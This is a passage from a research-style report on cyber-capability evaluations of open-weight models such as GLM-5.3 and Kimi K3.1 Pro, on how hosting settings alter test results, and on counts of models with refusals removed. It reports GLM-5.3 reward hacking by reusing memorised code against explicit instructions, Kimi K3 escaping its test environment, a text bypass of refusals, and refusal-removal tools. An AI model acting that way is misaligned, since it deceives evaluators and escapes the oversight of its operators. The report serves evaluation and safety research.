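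### GLM-5.3: several tests of one model

In August, Z.ai's own tests showed that GLM-5.3, another text-only model, still trailed the strongest closed models. It scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0 per cent for Claude Mythos 5, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. In a separate six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, is a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards.

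CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September. According to Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, it found GLM-5.3 more capable than any earlier open-weight model. Their own analysis, published twelve days later, describes GLM-5.3 as having strong capabilities for building complete exploits by itself, like Mythos Preview. The October article *GLM-5.3*, from the Spanish-language blog of the hosting company Donweb, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 per cent). This difference is small enough to be chance.

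Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only hosted access to its own models, so it has a commercial interest in people seeing open-weight models as dangerous. But government tests in the US and Japan also found a large advance in GLM-5.3's capability, so readers don't have to trust Anthropic on that point.

Its comparison of safeguards deserves more caution. Simple techniques that usually bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards all failed against Claude models, but Fasano and colleagues tested Claude with its safeguards on. The result supports the view that a hosted service can block simple attacks, but it doesn't show how well Claude's weights alone would resist them. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can run its weights alone.

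#### How the settings changed a score from 0.61 to 8.34

Japan's AI Safety Institute tested GLM-5.3 on the same 41 V8 flaws and published the results on 30 October. Its tests show how easily a tester can miss a capability. GLM-5.3 at first averaged only 0.61 points out of 16, while the older GLM-5.2 had scored 2.80, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

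The institute checked its records and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for grading on 32 of the 41 tasks, so the model could have written working exploits on those tasks and still received no points. The records contained the model's reasoning for only 6.4 per cent of its turns.

The institute then changed the software that passed information to the model so that it sent the model's earlier reasoning back, kept that reasoning in the model's context, and explicitly requested reasoning mode. After these changes, GLM-5.3 submitted work on every task and averaged 8.34 points. GLM-5.2 rose much less, to 3.37, and Opus 4.8 scored 5.22. Because the institute made all three changes at once, it couldn't tell which mattered most.

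The new results also included complete attacks. GLM-5.3 reached the highest level on eight tasks and achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of them. Opus 4.8 reached that level on one task and GLM-5.2 on none. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 tasks cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per task, and took about 74 hours.

The test ran V8 without the sandbox that isolates it in a real browser, so a successful exploit would not be enough to take over someone's computer. The flaws were also public, so the model may have learned about them in training. The institute therefore doesn't claim that GLM-5.3 can find and exploit unknown flaws. But it also warns that failing to find a capability under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model lacks it.

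#### Different scores for the same model

The table collects ExploitBench results for three models that more than one organisation tested. The Japanese results come from 日本時事新聞, which also gives CAISI's September score as about 9.8 points out of 16.

| Model | Tester | Score | Known differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, July | 21.4% | CAISI's own version of the test |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI, July | 24% | — |
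| GLM-5.2 | Japan's institute | 17.5%, then 21.0% | One attempt per flaw; before and after the new settings |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, August | 54.4% | Developer's own test |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, September | About 61% | Best of three attempts per flaw |
| GLM-5.3 | Japan's institute | 3.8%, then 52.1% | One attempt per flaw; before and after the new settings |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | CAISI, July | 38.1% | Outer safeguards off |
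| Claude Opus 4.8 | Japan's institute | 32.6% | One attempt per flaw |

Apart from the faulty first run, the testers' results agree fairly well. GLM-5.3 scores far above GLM-5.2 in every valid comparison, and Z.ai's figure for its own model lies between those of the two government institutes. CAISI's higher score for GLM-5.3 is unsurprising because CAISI kept the best of three attempts at each task, which can raise a model's result but not lower it.

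Differences of a few points between reports mean little. GLM-5.2's score differed by almost 3 points between two reports published within a week of each other, one by CAISI and the other by CAISI and AISI together. A developer could make a new model look slightly better than a rival by choosing which of the rival's published scores to compare it with.

#### Attacks in several stages

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 more broadly in 13 scenarios based on real incidents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). In each, the model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover from failed approaches.

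GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three of them at least once each. It moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own scripts. Irregular called this the strongest result it had seen from an open-weight model. Among closed models, Irregular first saw similar progress with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. This gap is slightly longer than AISI's estimate, though Irregular used different tasks.

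### Kimi K3.1 Pro catches up with Mythos 5

AISI published its test of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 8 December. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) calls it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on the institute's new ranges, which have stronger protections than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Both models used the same agent software and standard hacking tools, had no internet access, and could use up to 200 million tokens per attempt. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it through its API.

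| Range | Starting point | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10 attempts; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Outside the network, with no passwords and one vulnerable website | Completed 1 of 10 attempts | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
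| Zero Energy | A hardened network with no known route in | Completed none of 12 attempts | Completed none of 12 attempts |

"Comparable" here means that AISI found no clear difference between the two models, which is weaker than showing that they are equal. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent, and two in ten with a rate of about 3 to 56 per cent. Faisal reports that AISI says it can't rule out modest differences. The models' similar average step counts make a large difference on Doing Life less likely.

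K3.1 Pro was still behind the strongest closed models of December. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into Zero Energy (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about four and a half months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is why AISI says the gap has "broadly held". An unrestricted copy took slightly longer, almost five months, because Moonshot didn't publish the weights until November. In July, it was unclear whether open models would soon repeat the large advances that closed models had made in the spring. On these ranges, K3.1 Pro repeated them after the usual delay, even though Moonshot had cut some of its hacking data.

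The tests covered only attacks on networks, so they don't show whether K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 at writing exploits. The networks had no human or automated defenders and no cloud services, and the designers had planted a route into both Doing Life ranges. According to Martin, AISI said that success on either range doesn't necessarily show that a model could break into a well-defended network.

Each successful attack cost about $42, not counting failed attempts. Three of ten attempts on Doing Life succeeded, so if a failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, an attacker would spend about $140 per success. Either amount would be trivial to a criminal group.

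K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and the institute didn't need to jailbreak or alter it. However, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), published through FAR.AI, reports that the model complied with only 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or hacking attacks. The paper also describes a simple way to bypass these refusals, which worked on up to 99.4 per cent of requests.

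Like GLM-5.2, K3.1 Pro often refused openly harmful questions but refused none of the practical hacking tasks. Other open models had also refused few practical tasks. In AISI's July tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only occasionally, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its compiled form), and AISI got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

A security team testing its own company's network would give an agent much the same instructions as a criminal would, so a model trained to refuse every exploit task would also refuse to help defenders. Only a hosted service can check whether the customer owns the target.

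### Biology

There is much less independent evidence about biology. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biology questions, it answered more of them than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models did. As with hacking, public jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed.

These results measure how GLM-5.2 responds to requests and provide little evidence of what it can do. CAISI graded answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, and measured detail by the share of relevant keywords. A confident but wrong answer could contain all the right keywords and mislead someone who tried to follow it. The US models also had their outer filters on, including specialised ones where the developer had set them up, so the filters may account for some of the difference between those models and GLM-5.2.

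The later government tests of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro concentrated on hacking. Struppek and colleagues included biological and chemical requests, but their headline figures also measure compliance. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss and SecureBio's further tests therefore remain more informative about biological capability than any of these evaluations, even though gpt-oss is older and text-only.

### Models that break their instructions

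Most of these tests measure whether a model will help a malicious user. A model can also cause harm by ignoring a well-meaning user's instructions, which is more a problem of alignment than of misuse.

Irregular found some evidence of this in GLM-5.3. The company put flaws into open-source code and asked the model to find them. According to Pogorelec, code memorised from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined. GLM-5.3 could compare the altered code with the original it had memorised, which is different from spotting an unfamiliar flaw. The instructions at this stage did not forbid this.

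In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code word for word anyway and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the expected result by breaking a rule central to the task. A tester who checked only the final answers would have counted these runs as successes.

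Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so the behaviour isn't specific to open-weight models. The violations are still a warning for anyone who gives GLM-5.3 access to real systems, because a person running a private copy has to do all the monitoring. Irregular advises operators to monitor the model's reasoning and actions as well as its results.

Security researchers reported in the summer that Kimi K3 had left its test environment. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) mentions this among several such incidents with AI agents. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports that in December an independent tracker of how models behave as agents ranked open-weight models worst.

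### What a model adds for an attacker

None of the hacking tests described above directly measures how much an open-weight model would help a real attacker. The model worked alone in these tests, and the expert time of 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate. To measure the help directly, researchers could give two similar groups of people the same target, let only one group use the model, and compare how often and how quickly each group succeeds.

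Some people doubt that the added danger is large. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same software flaws without models such as Mythos, which are often expensive and hard to access. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* note that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe.

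Both arguments are weaker when applied to open weights. K3.1 Pro is neither expensive nor hard to get, and it would most help people who lack a professional researcher's skills. OpenAI also kept GPT-5.5 behind filters and account checks, so its uneventful launch is poor evidence about a model without those safeguards. GLM-5.3 is a better test. Donweb's article cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed in early October, more than a month after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. That counts against the most alarming predictions, although investigators would often struggle to tell which model an attacker had run in private.

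The argument for a larger effect is that criminals need help with many kinds of work. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* describes a criminal economy in which no single task holds everyone back, but a private AI agent could speed up many tasks at once. One person could direct several agents as they break into networks, keep their access and spread to other machines. The range tests make this more plausible because K3.1 Pro carried out all the steps of an attack in sequence, but they don't show how it would perform against defenders who respond.

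The answer also depends on which other models attackers can download. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than two months when K3.1 Pro's came out, so K3.1 Pro added only the capabilities that GLM-5.3 and other open models lacked. AISI did not report GLM-5.3's performance alongside K3.1 Pro's on the new ranges. Comparing those two models would better show the effect of Moonshot's release than comparing K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5.

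## How hosting changes test results

Whoever hosts an open-weight model chooses the precision of the weights, the software that runs them, the text placed around each prompt, the length limits and any filters. These choices can make two systems with the same original weights behave differently, so a test result applies only to the system that was tested.

### CAISI's set-up for GLM-5.2

For its July 2026 test of GLM-5.2, which takes only text, CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used 8-bit weights instead of the 16-bit originals because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version to its own users. It followed Z.ai's recommendations for the system prompt, the length limits and the randomness of the output.

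A mistake in any of these settings could make a good model look weak. To check for this, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's science and mathematics scores. The match makes a serious error unlikely and suggests that 8-bit storage did little harm to these skills. This check doesn't test whether the model refuses the same requests at both precisions.

CAISI did not use Z.ai's API or any other company's hosted copy. It warns that those services might give different results, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

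### Quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a limited set of values. Four bits allow 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Eight bits allow 256 values, so the rounding errors are much smaller.

The version a developer tests may not be the one people use. Meta ran its Llama 4 benchmarks on 16-bit weights but also distributes an 8-bit version of Maverick. Verma (2026) warns in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that the effect of quantization varies with the task and the software. A good mathematics score at 8 bits is therefore weak evidence about refusals at 4 bits. CAISI tested GLM-5.2's refusals only at 8 bits. Measuring the effect of quantization would require sending the same harmful and borderline requests to the 8-bit version and one at a different precision.

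### Serving software and hidden defaults

An inference engine is the software that loads a model's weights and generates text. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five popular engines and compared the results with those from a reference implementation, Hugging Face's Transformers library. They kept the weights, the processor and the stated settings the same, and had the models always pick the most likely next token.

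The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, for a small dense reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B. It scored 78.5 per cent on the school mathematics test GSM8K with Transformers and 61.9 per cent with the engine Ollama. Much of the gap came from two easily missed defaults. Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalized the model for repeating words, which is a problem in mathematics because solutions have to repeat numbers and symbols. Switching off that penalty raised the score by 11.7 points.

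The same model's vulnerability to jailbreaks also varied by 8.9 points between engines on JailbreakBench, a set of tests for getting round refusals. A developer could therefore measure an acceptable jailbreak rate on one engine while users of another got a noticeably less safe system. This result comes from one small model, and hidden default settings may explain part of it.

Most of the other gaps were smaller. Two of the five models, both versions of Qwen3 30B, are mixtures of experts. Their scores varied by at most 0.4 points on GSM8K, but by up to 5.3 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.7 on a coding test. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so 5.3 points is about ten questions.

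### Prompts and scoring

Chat models are trained on text that follows a template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the system prompt, the user's message and the model's reply. If a host gets the template slightly wrong, the model receives text in a format it was not trained on. Instructions in the prompt also affect scores. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, scores were 5–10 per cent lower.

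That difference could have changed a ranking. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on one mathematics test, just above DeepSeek V4 Pro's 97.1. A 5–10 per cent drop would have lowered GLM-5.2's score to about 89–94 per cent, below DeepSeek's if that had stayed the same.

Part of the benefit may come from making answers easier for the scoring software to find. Verma scored one set of answers from a small Qwen3 model using three different rules for locating the final number, and the scores ranged from 54.6 to 90.4 per cent. Similarly, a safety test that searches for standard refusal phrases can miss a refusal in unusual words.

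### Length limits

Hosts limit how much a model can write. In another of Verma's experiments, the same Qwen3 model scored 0.08 per cent on GSM8K when it could write only 8 tokens and 93.18 per cent when it could write 1,024. A limit of 8 is unrealistic for a serious evaluation, but much higher limits can also cut off reasoning models. With its reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model used all of them on reasoning and scored 8.4 per cent. A model cut off this way in a safety test might seem harmless because it never reached the dangerous part of its answer.

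Hosts also limit how much text a model can take in. Meta gives Scout a maximum of 10 million tokens, but in 2025 Amazon's Bedrock service offered 3.5 million and Cloudflare initially offered 131,000. For Maverick, Amazon listed 1 million tokens on Bedrock and 128,000 in a description of another of its services. Longer inputs need more working memory for every user, so hosts have a practical reason to set lower limits.

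An evaluator using Cloudflare's service couldn't have tested a jailbreak spread across a million tokens, but someone running Scout on large enough servers could have tried one. A low context limit can also cause an agent to lose its safety instructions during a long task, if the software drops the oldest text to make room.

### Tools and budgets

An agent's results depend on the program that passes messages between the model and its tools. Changes to that program raised GLM-5.3's exploit score more than tenfold in the Japanese institute's tests. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a software-engineering benchmark, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and budgets.

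Budgets need exact definitions because an agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step. CAISI counts each token the model writes in full, each new input token at 23 per cent, and every input token, including repeats, at another 2 per cent. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 400,000 new ones, and its total input with all the rereading is 10 million. Its weighted use is

100,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 392,000

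That is within CAISI's limit of 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. The same agent would have had to stop very early under a simple limit of 500,000 total tokens.

### Filters added by the host

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters, to match what someone running only the weights would have. A company hosting the same model could add filters, and Llama Guard 4, which caught 69 per cent of unsafe answers in Meta's English text tests, gives a rough idea of their effect. If a model gave unsafe answers to 20 per cent of harmful requests, a filter with that catch rate would cut the rate customers see to about 6 per cent. It would also block some safe answers, so the service would seem more restrictive than the model.

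Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the hacking tasks AISI gave it through Moonshot's API, so any filters there didn't block them. If it had refused some, AISI would have needed the weights to tell whether the model or a filter was responsible.

### How small errors change which experts run

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of the steps can affect the answer. msuiche's *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable* gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Engines and processors order their sums differently, which produces tiny differences in any model's calculations.

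In a mixture-of-experts model, the router can turn a tiny numerical difference into a large one. If two experts score 1.0002 and 1.0001 for the last place on a token's list, a rounding error of 0.0002 can reverse their order and send the token through a different expert. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) points out that the change is most abrupt in a model that runs one expert per token, because the swap replaces the token's only expert. Llama 4 also runs only one routed expert per token, but its shared expert runs whichever one is chosen.

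A model often uses different experts for the same text when it runs on different software. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B solve 2,048 mathematics problems in an inference engine, then put the same text through a training engine. The two engines chose different experts in about 10 per cent of routing decisions, and 94 per cent of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared vLLM and Transformers, two programs that evaluators often use. A small Qwen model used the same experts in both programs, across all 24 layers, at only 8 per cent of sampled positions.

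Most swaps have little effect on the output. Ma and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the gap between the two engines' token probabilities. The divergence was 0.0015 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.0006 for a smaller dense model. When they made the training engine reuse the inference engine's choice of experts, the mixture-of-experts divergence fell to 0.00075, so routing accounted for most of the difference between the models. Large disagreements between the engines were rare in the mixture-of-experts model, but about ten times as common as in the dense one.

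Even a rare disagreement can change the rest of an answer, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence*, Zhu (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a text model that runs six routed experts per token, and changed only the order in which one layer added up their outputs. The prompt was a Chinese phrase meaning "a friend called yesterday". Depending on the order, the model continued with a story about layoffs, hiring or something else. The experiment shows that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often, because Zhu searched for such cases and used a form of rounding that differs from the model's normal one.

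Pape and colleagues give a better idea of the usual effect on scores, because they ran every test with 12 random seeds, one request at a time. On GPQA Diamond, most combinations of model and engine gave the same score every time. With vLLM, scores for the two Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models varied by ±1.4 and ±2.6 points, compared with ±0.6 for a dense Qwen3 model and no variation for the DeepSeek model. Two models are too few to establish a general rule. None of these experiments on routing measured refusals.

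### Other users' requests

A busy host processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the answers. The engine may group its sums differently for a large batch, which changes the rounding. The AI company Thinking Machines identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason hosted models answer identical requests differently (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to msuiche, the company's researchers sent the same request 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large mixture-of-experts model, and got 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens.

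Dense models have this problem too. Thinking Machines released code that keeps the calculation the same at any batch size, and demonstrated it on a dense Qwen3 model running in vLLM.

Two other batch effects are specific to mixture-of-experts models and depend on how the host has set up the routing. The first occurs when the host limits how many tokens each expert can process. If a batch has 1,000 tokens and each is routed to 8 of 64 experts, an expert gets 125 tokens on average. A limit of 1.5 times the average allows 187, and the expert skips any beyond that. Whether it skips a token from one person's request can then depend on what other people have sent.

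He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, limited each expert in OLMoE to 1.5 times the average number of tokens per expert. The model's mean score on eight benchmarks fell from 64.0 to 55.1 per cent when experts skipped whichever tokens came last in the batch, but only to 63.1 per cent when they skipped the tokens with the lowest router scores. He and colleagues also note that mixture-of-experts models often run without any limit, in which case this effect doesn't occur.

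Capacity limits can also create a privacy risk. In a laboratory test, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, 2024) recovered nearly all of another user's secret text. They used only the first two layers of Mixtral, replaced its normal routing with one in which experts choose tokens, and assumed the attacker could control the batch. The test doesn't show that any commercial service is vulnerable.

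The second effect comes from routing that saves time by reusing experts. In a batch of 16 tokens, each using 8 of 128 experts, a layer loads about 82 different experts on average. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to load fewer. The method guarantees each token only its top few experts and fills its remaining places with experts already loaded for other tokens. This cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39 per cent for Qwen3-30B and 15 per cent for Qwen3-235B, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

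A request processed alone, however, has no other tokens to share experts with. In one setting that guaranteed three experts, Qwen3-30B scored 80.0 per cent on a mathematics competition when tokens could share experts, but 51.2 per cent with only the three. A host that left this setting on could offer a much weaker model at quiet times, such as at night, than at busy ones. *BASE* (2026) proposes a related method that limits how many experts the engine loads for each batch. Both methods are research proposals, and neither paper provides evidence that commercial hosts use them.

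### Moonshot's attempt to check hosts

Moonshot AI found that its models often performed differently when other companies hosted them. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* says users had reported strange benchmark scores since the release of the K2 Thinking model. Many of these cases came from wrong sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Further tests still found widespread differences between hosts.

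In April 2026, Moonshot released the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6. It has six parts:

- a check that the host enforces the required sampling settings
- a five-minute test of reading text in images
- a harder set of image questions, to find errors in how the host prepares pictures
- long mathematics problems, to find memory faults and damage from quantization that short tests miss
- a test of whether the model calls tools at the right times and in the right format
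- a full coding task for an agent, which Moonshot has not released publicly

Testers can then compare the host's scores with those of Moonshot's own API, which include 91.0 per cent on the first image test and 98.4 per cent in mathematics. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes an adapted version of the first check, which sends deliberately wrong settings to see whether the host rejects them.

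The image tests make the verifier especially useful for multimodal models, since a text benchmark wouldn't reveal a fault in how a host prepares images. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can fix problems before release, and it plans to publish a ranking of hosts. Moonshot sells access to its own API, so it benefits if customers distrust competing hosts, but anyone can run the published tests.

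None of the verifier's six parts tests refusals, so a host could match every reference score while using a system prompt or filter that changes how the model handles dangerous requests. A host that passes once may also change its settings later. Adding a small set of harmful and borderline requests, with reference refusal rates, would extend the verifier to safety.

### A score for a model nobody could download

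The dispute over Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 involved a bigger difference between the tested and released models than hosting alone can cause. The LMArena rating of 1417 that Meta advertised belonged to an experimental version it had not released. In the launch statement reproduced by Willison, Meta's head of generative AI mentioned the rating in a sentence praising Maverick's ratio of performance to cost. Someone reading quickly could easily take 1417 as the rating of the downloadable model.

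LMArena's ratings depend on which answers people prefer, so extra training in conversational style could raise a model's rating without making it better at science or coding. On this kind of scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of comparisons, so even a moderate difference between the two versions would matter. Outsiders also couldn't test on their own computers which requests the experimental version refused, or assume that the released version refused the same ones.

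### What an evaluation should record

Many researchers don't report how they ran a model. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 conference papers that ran open-weight models locally and released no code, and only 36 per cent of these papers named the engine. The table lists the minimum information needed to repeat a test on downloaded weights and compares it with CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. The list is based mainly on recommendations from Pape and colleagues and from Verma.

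| What to record | CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Exact files, with their revision code | Names the model and Hugging Face, but no revision |
| Precision of the weights | 8-bit |
| Hardware | H200, B200 and B300 processors |
| Engine, version and optimization settings | Missing |
| Batch size, and any expert limits or altered routing | Missing |
| System prompt, template and special instructions | Z.ai's recommended system prompt; prints the mathematics prompt in full |
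| Sampling settings and length limits | "Developer-recommended", without the values |
| Agent software and budget | Names the software and gives the limits |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals on, no added filters |
| Scoring method | Describes it for each test |

CAISI's report is more detailed than most, but another laboratory would still have to guess the engine and the batch size. For tests with length limits, Verma also recommends reporting how many answers reached the limit.

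Someone testing a hosted copy can't record all of this, because the host controls much of it and may change it without notice. Pape and colleagues recommend reporting the provider, the exact model name, the date and every setting sent with the request, and repeating important tests later. Some services pass requests on to several hosts, so the tester should also record which host answered each one.

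Evaluators should also publish the result for each question. A model can have the same average score on two hosts while getting different questions right on each. In a safety test, it could have the same refusal rate on both while answering different dangerous requests.

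## Records of use and misuse after release

Laboratory tests show what a released model can do, but not who uses it or for what. Evidence about use comes from download logs, traffic through hosting services, public collections of modified models and reports of specific incidents.

### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded them 2.04 billion times, six times the total a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million downloads and Meta's Llama for 476 million. DeepSeek's models had reached 128 million in January.

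Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes text and images, was the most downloaded model in May, with 207 million downloads. The table gives figures for some larger mixture-of-experts models.

| Model | Total parameters | Inputs | Downloads by 23 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | Text | 68.3 million |
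| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | Text | 37.8 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | Text | 24.8 million |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 47 billion | Text | 21.2 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | Text, images | 11.7 million |
| GLM-5 (8-bit version) | 744 billion | Text | 7.9 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | Text, images, video | 3.8 million |

Neither Llama 4 Scout nor Maverick was among the ten most downloaded models in its size class.

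Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files, so its download counts don't measure how many people use a model. Automated software tests can fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a hosting company may download a large model once and serve it to millions of people.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) limits repeat counting by including at most one download of a model per user per day. In its sample of the most popular models, mixture-of-experts designs made up 1.6 per cent of downloads in 2025, about seven times their earlier share. The sample also includes image classifiers and other small tools, so the figure is weak evidence of which chatbots people use.

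Another measure is the number of derivatives, models made by adapting an existing one. Qwen accounted for 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 and Llama for 11 per cent, according to Lambert and Brand. Totals depend on the counting rule, and Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged with the name. Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, but the count doesn't distinguish a medical assistant from a model trained to stop refusing requests.

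### Hosted traffic and private copies

Hosting services can measure how much text a model processes. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, gave Lambert and Brand its monthly figures for the ten most-used open models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 309 billion parameters, came out in December 2025 and had 27 per cent of this traffic by January 2026, without a matching rise in downloads. Llama's share fell from 37 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August, although it still had the second-highest download total.

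Chinese models still led on the OpenRouter marketplace in August 2026, when seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's figures overrepresent models that lack an API elsewhere.

Vercel runs a similar gateway for companies' applications. Its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 29 per cent of the gateway's tokens in June, up from 11 per cent in April, but accounted for less than 4 per cent of spending. Customers therefore paid at most about a tenth as much per token for open-weight models as for the others. Low prices may explain much of the growth, and they also make long agent tasks, which use many tokens, cheap to run.

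None of these services can observe a model running on someone's own computer. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 machines in 130 countries over 293 days that were running open models and accepting connections from the internet. Nearly half had settings that let the model use tools, for example to run code. A computer behind an ordinary firewall would not appear in such a scan, so the number of private installations is probably much higher. The scan also can't show what most of the owners were doing.

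### Counting models with refusals removed

People who remove a model's refusals often publish the result under a name such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", so researchers can count many of these models by searching for those terms. In the most recent count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for such terms in English, Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything from 15 known producers. GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected about 30 per cent as irrelevant.

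That left 3,471 original altered models from January 2024 to early March 2026. Another 8,164 entries were compressed copies of altered models, which are easier to run on home computers. Three accounts made 52 per cent of these copies. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of these accounts, but copies of its models remain elsewhere.

Heretic is a program that removes a model's refusals with a single command. Producers published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month afterwards. By early 2026, 54 per cent of new altered models were made with Heretic. The other 46 per cent would be about 155 a month, still well above the old rate, so Heretic probably explains only part of the growth. Its true share may be higher than 54 per cent, because some users may have left the program's name out of their descriptions.

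No person checked GPT-5's labels, and the team did not run the models. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) did test a sample of models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They first mapped how models and training datasets on Hugging Face derive from one another. A neural network then used known examples to infer which other models would lack safeguards. For instance, a model trained on a dataset with all the refusals deleted was probably unsafe, even if its description didn't mention this.

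The method identified 11,598 "uncensored" models. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful prompts to 84 of them, and the models complied 69 per cent of the time on average, compared with 23 per cent for 22 models labelled as having safeguards. The labels are therefore informative about compliance, although many altered models still refuse some requests.

The total of 11,598 overstates how many distinct models had their refusals deliberately removed. It includes 8,647 compressed models, mostly repackaged versions of others on the list. It also includes models that never had safeguards to remove, such as the original Mistral 7B, which people had downloaded about 20 million times.

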